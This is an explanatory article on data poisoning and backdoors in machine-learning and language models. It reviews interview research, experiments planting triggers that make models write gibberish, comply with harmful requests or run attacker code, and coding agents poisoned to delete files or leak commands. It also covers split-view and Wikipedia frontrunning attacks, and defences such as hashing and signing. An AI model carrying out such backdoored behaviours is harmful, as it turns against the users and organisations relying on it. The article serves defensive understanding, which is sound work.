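# Can managers recognise hacked training data, and how can the security of an AI system be measured?

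## What is hacked training data, and who asked whether managers can recognise it?

Training data is the set of examples a machine-learning model learns from. "Hacked" training data is a loose name for examples that someone has deliberately added or changed so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Security researchers call this data poisoning. The attacker does not need to alter the model's software, and the finished model may behave normally in almost every case, which is a large part of why poisoning is hard to recognise.

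In *Trusting the Needle in the Haystack* (2022), Shukla, Parada and Pearlson concluded from 20 interviews that managers may be unable to tell hacked data from unhacked data, and that there is no well-accepted measure of an AI system's security. The three worked with a cybersecurity research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Sloan School of Management. How models learn affects which conclusions their interviews can support.

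### How a model learns, and how its answers return as data

*Cybersecurity Management of AI/ML Applications*, an earlier paper from the same group (Shukla, Wrenn and Pearlson, 2020), describes a hypothetical medical diagnosis system. A doctor enters the patient's temperature, age, sex and medical history, and whether the patient has a cough. The system returns a list of probable diagnoses, each with a likelihood and a suggested treatment. These are only recommendations, and the doctor and patient decide whether to follow them.

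To build such a system, developers gather the records of past patients whose diagnosis is already on file. Write x for the symptoms in a record and y for the recorded diagnosis. The model is a function f with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. Training means adjusting θ until the average error over all n records is as small as the developers can make it:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

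Here L is the loss function, a penalty that grows as the predicted diagnosis departs from the recorded one, y. The formula does not compare y with the patient's actual condition. If somebody has changed "pneumonia" to "viral infection" in some of the records, training penalises the model for answering "pneumonia" in those cases and pushes its parameters towards the wrong diagnosis.

Large models usually go through more than one round of training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes pretraining from fine-tuning. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of data. Fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained model to a particular task. A hospital might download a model pretrained by another organisation and fine-tune it on its own patients' records.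 The hospital would then depend on pretraining data that its staff have never seen.

A model could score well on its training records simply by memorising them, so developers hold some records back, train on the rest, and measure how often the model is right on the held-out patients. This guards well against memorising but poorly against tampering. If somebody corrupted the records before the developers split them, the held-out records contain the same false diagnoses, and the model is marked correct for reproducing them. If the held-out records are clean, they may include no patient for whom the tampering changes the model's answer. Suppose it changes the answer only for patients with some rare feature, who make up a fraction q of the held-out records. Measured accuracy can then fall by at most q. With two such patients in 10,000, the fall is at most 0.02 percentage points, far too little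 for anyone to notice.

According to the summary in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 study by Alber and colleagues found that a medical language model gave more harmful answers after they put medical misinformation into its training data, but its scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

Training data also keeps arriving after the launch. In the imagined hospital, the patient's symptoms become a new x and the diagnosis the doctor accepted becomes its y. This feedback loop can carry errors as easily as corrections. If a doctor accepts a wrong recommendation, it becomes a training example that supports the same mistake next time. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by American, Australian, New Zealand and British security agencies including the US National Security Agency (NSA), therefore recommends that organisations protect user feedback to the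 same standard as the original training data.

### Poisoning, backdoors, integrity and provenance

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, either by inserting new examples or by modifying existing ones. Some poisoning just makes a model worse. Other poisoning creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, an adversary might add an odd phrase to the notes field in some of the hospital's training records and give all of those records the diagnosis "healthy". A model may learn that the phrase means "healthy". It would then diagnose any patient whose notes include the phrase as healthy, while still giving everyone else a sensible diagnosis. For images, Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a small square of white pixels. They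 add that the trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, since otherwise the model's performance would suffer and its users would grow suspicious.

Poisoning is easy to confuse with an evasion attack, in which the training data and the model are sound and the attacker alters only the input when the model is used. For example, an attacker might alter a scan so that the model misreads it. Inspecting the training data would not reveal this attack.

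In its usual technical sense, data integrity covers less than a worried manager might want. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *data integrity* requires only that nobody has altered the data without authority since it was created, transmitted or stored. Shirey (2007) explains in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* that integrity in this sense concerns whether the values have stayed constant, not the information they represent or the trustworthiness of their source. A false diagnosis therefore has integrity if nobody has changed it since a clinic entered it.

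NSA uses a wider definition, taken from the US intelligence agencies. They define data integrity as the degree to which one can trust data because of its origin and history, among other things. A supplier who certifies the "integrity" of a dataset may therefore be promising only that the file is unchanged, while the buyer takes it to mean that the contents are trustworthy. The narrow sense is more useful here because someone can check it. The wider sense depends on provenance, the record of where data came from and what people have done to it since. For a diagnosis in the hospital's files, provenance would include the clinic that made it, the date, and every later correction with the name of whoever made it.

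### What the MIT Sloan group asked

Shukla and colleagues based their 2020 white paper on earlier research and public information, without interviews, and ended with hypotheses for further study. Their argument centres on a doctor who enters a patient's data and gets an unexpected diagnosis. The system may have found a pattern that a person would have missed, or somebody may have tampered with it. Testers of ordinary software know the right output beforehand. With AI systems they often do not, and people buy these systems precisely because they find things that humans overlook. An odd diagnosis is therefore weak evidence of an attack unless one knows how often an intact system produces odd diagnoses. This led the group to hypothesise that people find it difficult to tell a valid output from a hacked one, and that the more opaque the system is, the more likely a wrong recommendation is to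 go unnoticed.

The team then interviewed 20people in 15 organisations over four months: nine managers, four developers, four cybersecurity experts or consultants, two academics and a regulator. The organisations included banks or other financial firms, retailers, consultancies, technology companies and a healthcare startup. Shukla, Parada and Pearlson (2021) report in *Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems*, a working paper on the same interviews, that each interview lasted between half an hour and a little over an hour, and that the transcripts came to 60 pages, or about three pages per person.

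The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewers had prepared five questions but could depart from them. What vulnerabilities do you see in AI systems? How does managing their security differ from managing the security of other systems? Where do the biggest vulnerabilities come from? How do you measure the risk? What do you invest in to reduce it?

The team analysed the interviews using grounded theory, a qualitative research method in which researchers develop categories from the interviews instead of choosing them beforehand. The team labelled individual comments and grouped similar ones into themes. When a pattern appeared in early interviews, they asked later interviewees about it. This is normal in grounded theory, but it means the agreement among later interviewees was partly prompted, so it does not show that 20 people arrived at the same worry independently.

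Seven themes emerged. Three concern the need for human intervention, the importance of the system's purpose, and the influence of its surroundings, such as cloud hosting or company governance. The other four deal directly with hacked data and measurement.

The interviewees described a problem with unexpected outputs much like the doctor's. One asked, if nobody has a sense of whether the system is running normally, "how can they understand if we are being hacked?" Another had been working on how an operator could tell a buggy system from one under attack.

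Developers reported that they rarely start from scratch. They use other people's pretrained models and datasets, often without knowing how these were made. One interviewee worried about downloaded weights, the stored parameters of a finished model, and had no way of knowing whether someone had manipulated them.

The quantity of data was another concern. It arrives fast and contains a lot of noise (one person mentioned data that changes about every five minutes). Shukla and colleagues inferred that developers may be unable to validate it all before the system uses it, so malicious records could get through.

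When Shukla and colleagues asked whether an organisation had any metrics for the security of its AI systems, the interviewee replied, "I think nobody has asked me that yet." If anyone did ask, the answer would be qualitative. Data scientists had metrics for how well an algorithm performs and engineers had metrics for delay, but there was no standard for security. The researchers acknowledged that ordinary software also lacks a well-accepted security measure, but they thought the gap was more serious for AI, for reasons these interviews could not settle.

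Some of the organisations had improvised checks. One used a second system to audit the first by feeding it inputs as if a real user had typed them, and also followed up users' reports of anything odd. Another interviewee suggested tracking how the statistical distribution of inputs and outputs changes over time. Elsewhere, human auditors reviewed summary statistics. These precautions are sensible, but most of them monitor the system's behaviour, so they would miss a backdoor if nobody entered its trigger.

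### An odd output is not the same thing as a hacked record

The study concludes that managers may be unable to tell hacked data from unhacked data, but its best-supported theme is that people find it hard to tell a hacked *output* from a valid one. These are different claims, and the paper does not acknowledge the shift from one to the other.

None of the five prepared questions was about whether the interviewee had ever tried to pick altered records out of a dataset. One question was directly about measuring risk, so the claim that accepted measures were missing is better supported than the claim about recognising data. Two examples in the 2022 paper also stray from hacked training data, because they are evasion attacks on models whose training data nobody had touched. In one, researchers put small stickers on a road and a Tesla steered into the wrong lane. In the other, an image classifier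 labelled a slightly altered picture of a bus as an ostrich.

Shukla and colleagues come closer in their 2021 working paper, where they wrote that it was unclear whether managers could identify malicious data even if they could clean and validate every piece. The doubt is reasonable, but it is the researchers' own, and none of the interviewees they quote describes trying and failing to identify such data. One of their examples, which involves no attacker, is a skin-cancer detector that learned to treat ruler markings as a sign of melanoma because most of its training images of malignant lesions included a ruler.

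The claim that managers "cannot tell the difference" in the 2021 version was also softened to "may not be able to" in the 2022 version. Both versions use the same interviews, and the weaker claim fits them better.

Even so, the evidence is thin. The team interviewed only twenty people, fewer than half of them managers, and chose organisations where AI was important, so the answers cannot show how common a view was among managers generally. More seriously, the interviewees gave opinions about recognising hacked data, but none of them attempted it. A test of whether managers can do so would give them a mixture of clean and altered records, then count how many altered records they caught and how many clean ones they wrongly flagged. Shukla and colleagues did not attempt this, and their method was not meant for it.

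The interviews also took place no later than the spring of 2021, before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use, and the model that one worried developer named was ResNet, an image classifier. A manager today is more likely to be responsible for a system pretrained on a large part of the public internet. That probably strengthens the worries about third-party material and data volume, but the interviewees were not talking about such systems. In *An Executive Guide to Secure-by-Design AI*, Neto and Pearlson (2025) later proposed a practical framework for executives and applied it to a Brazilian bank. MIT Sloan's *What is secure-by-design-AI?* describes the framework as ten strategic questions and lists data poisoning among the hazards.

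### Four questions a manager may be asking

"Has someone hacked our data?" can mean at least four things, and each requires examining something different. In the hospital, these meanings might look like this.

| The question | What someone has to examine | A case where the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone alter the file? | The file, against a trusted record of its earlier state | An intruder changes diagnoses in the stored records after the hospital has approved them |
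| Was the data already bad at its source? | The contents, and the people or websites they came from | An outside clinic supplies false diagnoses, which the hospital stores faithfully |
| Does the model carry a backdoor? | The trained model | The hospital downloads a pretrained model with a backdoor and fine-tunes it on sound records |
| Did an attack produce this output? | One case: its input, the model and the innocent explanations | Someone edits a single patient's entry just before the system reads it |

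Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. The outside clinic's false diagnoses are in a file that nobody has altered. The model with a backdoor will still diagnose most patients correctly, so a doctor who knows about the backdoor still can't tell whether to believe today's result. An intruder may also have changed records that made no difference to the current patient.

Data can be bad at the source without malice, as the rulers in the skin-cancer images show. NSA warns that data from third parties may be wrong by accident or by intent. The model learns the same thing either way, but after an attack the manager needs to find out who did it and what else they touched, as well as improve data collection. Accidents and attacks can be hard to tell apart, and Shukla and colleagues observed that poor data governance can look like hacked or manipulated data.

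Models lose accuracy as the world moves away from their training data, a process called data drift. NSA advises that gradual change more likely indicates drift, while abrupt, dramatic change more likely indicates an attacker. This rule of thumb is a reasonable first guess, but it fails in both directions. One of NSA's own examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would be as abrupt as any attack. And a backdoor with a rare trigger produces no visible change until somebody uses it.

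## How much tampered data does it take to change a model?

To poison the imagined hospital's model, an attacker would have to get enough false records into its training data. In experiments since 2025, a few hundred documents have been enough for some kinds of tampering, while others have required far more. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text.

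### How bad data gets in

The public web is the most open route for tampering, because developers pretrain language models largely on text that automated crawlers copy from web pages, and anyone can put text on a web page. Getting that text into a training set is harder. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely an attacker is to succeed by posting comments on other people's pages. They multiplied the probabilities that a page has a comment section, that the comment survives when software extracts the text, and that the page then passes the developer's filters.

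$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

So roughly one attempt in 750 would succeed. The first number comes from about 182,000 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For the other two, the team replaced real comments with test text in stored copies of pages and ran the copies through one openly published set of cleaning tools. They assumed an attacker like an organised propaganda campaign, with one operator running many automated accounts. They posted nothing on live sites, so the estimate does not account for any defences those sites have against such accounts. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on a page, but they did not work for this attack because the crawler's copy does not contain the advert's text. Earlier researchers had used narrower methods, such as editing Wikipedia or buying expired web addresses that a published data set still listed.

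Downloaded data sets are another route for poisoned data. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes an attacker who contributes poisoned examples to an open data set that developers already trust. Insiders are a third route. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team at the think tank IAPS, warns that anyone with access to the training data can add poisoned examples without leaving obvious traces in the finished model. User feedback is a fourth route, for systems that learn from the answers their users accept.

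An insider or the owner of a data set might control a large part of a model's training data, but a stranger posting comments online will only ever control a tiny fraction. Tampering through public posts is therefore a serious threat only if that fraction is enough to change the model.

### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the two smallest sizes also on half and double that amount. The training sets therefore ranged from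 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

The attack tried to plant a crude behaviour in the model, writing gibberish after a trigger and behaving normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. To test the attack, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is about as hard to guess as a pick from 50 equally likely ones.

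The attack failed with 100 tampered documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier researchers had used a share of 0.1%, which would be about 155,000 documents of the same length in the largest training set.

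At the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into a training set. They consider this feasible with automated commenting. Gibberish is poorly suited to this method, though, because some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted kept their meaning.

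Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data, which developers often buy from outside contractors. In one set of experiments they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German on seeing a trigger. Somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the whole data set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In another, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The equation that best fitted those results was

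$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, n the size of the data set and β the number of poisoned examples. To hold the success rate steady as n grows, an attacker has to keep 0.86^β × ln n constant. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln n by only five-thirds, and three or four extra poisoned examples make up for it. If the share were what counted, the attacker would need a hundred times as many. The researchers caution that other equations might fit about as well, so the exact form deserves less trust than the weak dependence on n.

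Further training weakened these backdoors, though. Souly and colleagues took a model with the German-switching backdoor and trained it further on German questions with English answers. After 100 such examples, the backdoor's success rate fell below 30%. Similar training brought the rate close to zero in a second model, which had been poisoned during pretraining. This test favoured the defender, because the extra training targeted the behaviour that the researchers had planted, which a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't do.

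### A backdoor that outlasts clean training

An agent (a model that acts on a computer by itself) that runs an attacker's command is a more serious worry than a model that produces gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned web text could produce such an agent even if all later training used clean data. They built three models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the design of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained each model on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data in three stages, in which the models imitated good answers, learned which of two answers people prefer, and practised command-line tasks that software can check.

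The backdoor was supposed to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The team tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type during ordinary work.

With the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts in the largest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 tries produced the command. In the largest model, about 51% of individual tries did. With the rare-character trigger, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts. For the middle model, the success rate with the file-path trigger ranged from 24% to 84% depending on the random seed.

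Clean training did not remove the backdoor from the largest model. The backdoor's success rate averaged 30% straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives its tasks. The rate rose to 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, and was 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. In one run the rate after pretraining was 1.3%, so an early test could easily have missed the backdoor. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed it either, since the poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones after pretraining.

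Hu and colleagues cite the 250-document study as evidence that backdoors survive later training, although Souly and colleagues reported that theirs did not. Hu and colleagues' own result is better evidence of survival, but their training set, at 0.1% poison, held about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005%, the rare-character trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in the comparable run at the full dose, though this was a single run with the weaker trigger. Those 2,500 documents were short and totalled about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250. That amount of text rarely produced a working command in Hu and colleagues' experiment, although a similar amount reliably produced gibberish in the earlier one.

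The content of the documents mattered at least as much as their number. At the same 0.1%, documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose, such as a routine technical note, gave 92.7%, while documents that imitated a conversation with an agent gave 3.2%. Ordinary prose also gives a filter less to catch.

The opinions that Graf and colleagues planted lasted less well. The team trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favoured one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean instruction training, the gap shrank from 19 points to under 3, and larger models kept less of the bias than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. The two teams planted different things and used different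 later training, so neither trend necessarily holds for the much larger models that companies sell.

### Poisoned models for writing code

Developers increasingly download a finished model and let it write and run code on their own machines. In *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned data sets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make such coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of these researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and Northeastern University that measured how well the attack works.

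Here the attacker fine-tunes an open model on a partly poisoned set of examples and publishes the result as an improved version. The researchers used Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and about 2,400 solved coding tasks. They planted three behaviours: deleting the user's working files, leaking the commands the user types, and giving the attacker remote access. They then tested the agents on tasks like those in the training data and on five public code projects not used in training.

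On the unfamiliar projects, the one behaviour tested with few poisoned examples never succeeded when they amounted to 10% or less of the clean ones. At 25%, average success across the three behaviours ranged from 33% to 63%, and at 50% it ranged from 84% to 95%. The final mixture contained further clean examples, so the 50% level made up a quarter of the training data. On familiar tasks, success was at least 86% at the 25% level. A model can therefore learn a backdoor without carrying it over to new work, and a test on the wrong kind of task would overstate or understate the danger.

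The fine-tuning made the models worse at ordinary coding, which might have revealed the tampering. Further training on ordinary tasks restored much of the lost ability but left the backdoor in place. On one of two coding benchmarks, the smaller poisoned model then scored 35.6%, compared with 31.0% for the clean original, so a developer comparing the two on that benchmark would have had reason to choose the poisoned one.

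### Number or share?

Souly and colleagues argue that the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Their fine-tuning experiments are the best evidence for this, because they varied the amount of clean data a hundredfold while keeping the model the same. The pretraining evidence is a little weaker, because the models trained on the most clean data were also the largest. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could offset some of the effect of diluting the poisoned data.

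The later experiments do not really contradict the earlier results, because they never varied the number of poisoned examples separately from their share of the data. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens, so less poison meant both a smaller number and a smaller share. In the coding study, too, number and share rose together. If the clean set contained all 2,400 tasks, 10% comes to about 240 poisoned examples. That is close to the 250 that were enough to produce gibberish, but it had no effect on unfamiliar code. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a simple behaviour that the researchers tested before any later training could interfere, and is not a general threshold.

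The hospital example shows why the share of false records matters in some cases and not in others. Suppose 100 patients have identical symptoms and 50 of their records carry a false diagnosis. With the usual loss function, a model minimises its average error by giving the false diagnosis a probability equal to its share of those records, here 50%. If 9,900 honest records with the same symptoms are added, that probability falls to 0.5%. Now suppose the 50 false records also contain an odd phrase found nowhere else. Adding honest records doesn't contradict the link between the phrase and the false diagnosis, because none of them contains the phrase. Whether the model learns the link then depends on whether 50 examples are enough, not on their share of the data.

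This picture is idealised, but it suggests that the number of poisoned examples should matter most for a backdoor with a rare trigger, while their share of the data should matter most for a general bias that clean data can counteract. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data strengthened a backdoor, though the backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

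A manager therefore has reason to be wary of assurances given as percentages. If a supplier promises that no more than 0.01% of a 260-billion-token data set is suspect, that could still include about 15,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, roughly sixty times as many as they needed. Someone who publishes a poisoned checkpoint can reach even the 50% in the coding study, because that person chooses all of the training data.

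### Laboratory results and real incidents

All of these results come from laboratories, where researchers poisoned models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves. Unlike the victim of a real attack, they knew the trigger and had a clean model for comparison. To establish that someone had poisoned a deployed model, investigators would need to find the altered records, show that the alteration was deliberate, and show that it changed the model's behaviour. The most direct way to show that change is to retrain the model without the suspect records, which is very expensive for a large model.

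News reports also use "poisoned" for a different kind of attack. In November 2026, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents contained malicious code that stole login credentials for cloud and software-development services. The attackers had tampered with software, and no model had learned anything false. A company can tell whether it was exposed by checking whether it installed version 1.26.1 or 1.26.2. Poisoned training data has no version number to check, so the number of publicly confirmed cases is a poor guide to how often it happens.

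## Can checksums, signatures and records of origin show that data is clean?

A developer can use a cryptographic hash function to check whether a training data file has changed. The function turns a file of any length into a short string, called its hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256-bit hashes, and there is no publicly known way to find two files that share one. If a file's hash today matches the one recorded last month, the file is the same as it was then.

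An ordinary checksum is meant to catch accidental errors, such as those caused by a faulty disk. An intruder can often alter a file without changing its checksum, so only a cryptographic hash is much use against deliberate tampering.

### One altered record, step by step

Hashing a whole dataset as one file would show that something had changed, but not where. Developers can instead build a hash tree by hashing each record, then hashing the hashes in pairs until a single root hash remains.

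Suppose the imagined hospital has four records, 111, 122, 131 and 142. Each is a two-digit patient number followed by a diagnosis code, 1 for pneumonia and 2 for viral infection. A toy hash function squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Record 131 becomes 89, because 131² is 17,161, which is 176 × 97 + 89. The four hashes are 02, 43, 89 and 85. Neighbouring hashes are then joined and hashed again, so 0243 gives 73 and 8985 gives 35. Joining and hashing those two gives the root, because 7335 hashes to 11.

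An intruder then changes patient 13's diagnosis from pneumonia to viral infection.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 13's record | 131 | 132 |
| Hash of that record | 89 | 61 |
| Hash of the second pair | 35 | 44 |
| Root hash of the whole set | 11 | 08 |

Anyone who kept only the root can see that the set has changed. Anyone who kept the whole tree can also find the altered record. The first pair still gives 73, so the change must be in the second pair, and patient 14's hash is still 85, so the altered record is patient 13's. Each comparison halves the search, so finding one altered record among a million takes about 20 comparisons. (The toy function itself is useless for security. It has at most 97 possible outputs, and an intruder would soon find another set of records whose root is 11.)

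An intruder who can edit the records may also be able to replace the stored root, so developers add a digital signature. The hospital's data manager keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature for the root hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the root, but cannot use that key to sign a different root. The intruder could not produce a valid signature for 08 without stealing the private key.

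A matching hash therefore proves that the data is the same as when somebody first computed the hash, and a valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed it. Neither is evidence that patient 13 had pneumonia. If the hospital hashes and signs the outside clinic's false diagnoses on arrival, they will pass every later check. If a doctor then corrects one of them, the check will fail until somebody signs the new version.

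### Web addresses that change hands

Hashes are most useful when the data was sound at first and an attacker can replace it later. Many image datasets are open to this because their publishers distribute a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images, for reasons of cost, privacy or copyright. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that the images can change after the list is published. Web domains expire when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys one can put a different picture at the old address. They called this split-view poisoning because the publisher and the user see different images.

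They examined ten datasets and found that $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, control of 0.01% of the images cost no more than $60. The publishers of COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect their list, so on the day it came out, domains holding at least 0.1% of its images had already expired and were for sale for under $1,000 in total.

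To learn whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, returning an error page each time. In six months they counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out a real attack of this kind, but found only a domain speculator serving advertisements.

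Wikipedia has a different weakness, because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. Snapshots of English Wikipedia are taken on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy. Carlini and colleagues called this frontrunning. They estimated from records of past edits, without making any of their own, that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They acknowledged that account bans and limits on editing speed would lower these figures in practice.

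To defend against split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers include a SHA-256 hash of every image, so that download software can discard any image that no longer matches. Six datasets have since added such hashes. The team also wrote an optional check for the most popular download tool, which accounted for about three-quarters of the requests they logged.

The check also rejects many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset called Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online, had changed in some way. Resizing or recompressing a photograph changes its hash, just as tampering does, and since the team found no attack on this dataset, nearly all of these changes were presumably innocent. A perceptual hash, which stays the same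 when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more of the harmless images. But attackers can craft images to get past perceptual hashes, so the researchers did not consider them a real defence.

Publishing hashes also achieves nothing if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets already included hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, the team found only one that could verify them. Three datasets released after the team's first warning had no hashes.

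Hashes would not have helped with Wikipedia, because a malicious edit is already in the snapshot when it is hashed. Carlini and colleagues suggested holding each snapshot back for a day and applying corrections from trusted moderators before release. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that moderators undo from 50% to 90%. The defence depends on moderators recognising malicious edits. General web crawls, such as Common Crawl, have neither moderators nor a trusted original to compare against.

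### What the security agencies recommend

In May 2025, the NSA and its partner agencies issued guidance that draws on this research and treats altered files and malicious contents as separate problems (NSA, 2025). To catch altered files, the agencies recommend that organisations hash their data in storage and in transit and sign the original version. Anyone who later revises the data should sign the new version, using signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The agencies also recommend keeping a signed, append-only ledger of changes, which people can add entries to but not remove them from. If the training database fails its certificate check, the organisation should abort the training run and audit the database.

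The ledger also records where the data came from. If one of a clinic's diagnoses turns out to be false, the hospital can look up everything else from that clinic, but the ledger can't show that the diagnoses are true. For images and other media, the agencies recommend content credentials, which are signed metadata that can record a file's origin and edits. They add that credentials alone are not enough to determine whether the content is true.

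Most measures against malicious contents do not use hashes. The agencies advise organisations to inspect data before accepting it, scan it for anomalies with software, remove inaccurate material, and combine several models so that the rest can outvote a poisoned one. With web-crawled data, a developer might trust a caption only if it appears with the same image on many sites. These measures work only if a person or program can recognise bad content, or if the attacker cannot tamper with enough of the data or models.

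The agencies also suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples if there are only a few. This may work against a general bias, but it looks doubtful against a backdoor, because Souly and colleagues later found that a hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data barely weakened one.

NSA also tells buyers to consider requiring formal certification that datasets and models are free from *known* compromised data. A supplier that has never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign such a certificate. Buyers would learn more if suppliers described their filtering methods and provided test results, which the agencies also suggest. The agencies call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now.

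### Signed models and missing records

An organisation that downloads a finished model can check it much as it would a dataset. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The publisher signs a list of every file in the model, including its weights and settings, with a hash for each. The list can also include datasets. The user recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the list. Publishers can use their own keys or sign through Sigstore, a free service that ties signatures to a login identity and records them in a public log (*Sentry*, 2025).

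Since March 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own online catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Kaggle, a Google site where people share models and datasets, has also integrated the same signing format.

Signing protects well against a website or intruder that swaps the model on its way to the user, but not against a malicious publisher. The attacker in Syros and colleagues' coding study, who publishes a poisoned model as an improved version, could sign it with a valid key. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition, therefore has users decide whether they trust the signer before they check the signature. CoSAI also recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication.

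A signature can also cover statements about the model. CoSAI distinguishes between claims that the files are the publisher's and provenance claims, which describe the process and inputs that produced them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, a 2026 proposal, would link a model's hash to a statement listing its dataset versions, sampling rules, training code and settings. A user could then confirm that the statement belongs to the exact model they downloaded, but the signature would still only show who made the statement.

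Most models lack even an unsigned statement of their training data in their metadata. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them, and found that the metadata listed training datasets for only 7.1% of them. It listed the model they were built from for 29.6%. Some developers may describe their data in accompanying text, but software that traces a model's origins cannot rely on that. The signing format that Maruseac and colleagues introduced in June 2025 did not yet include information about training data, though they planned to add it.

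### Proving what a model learned from

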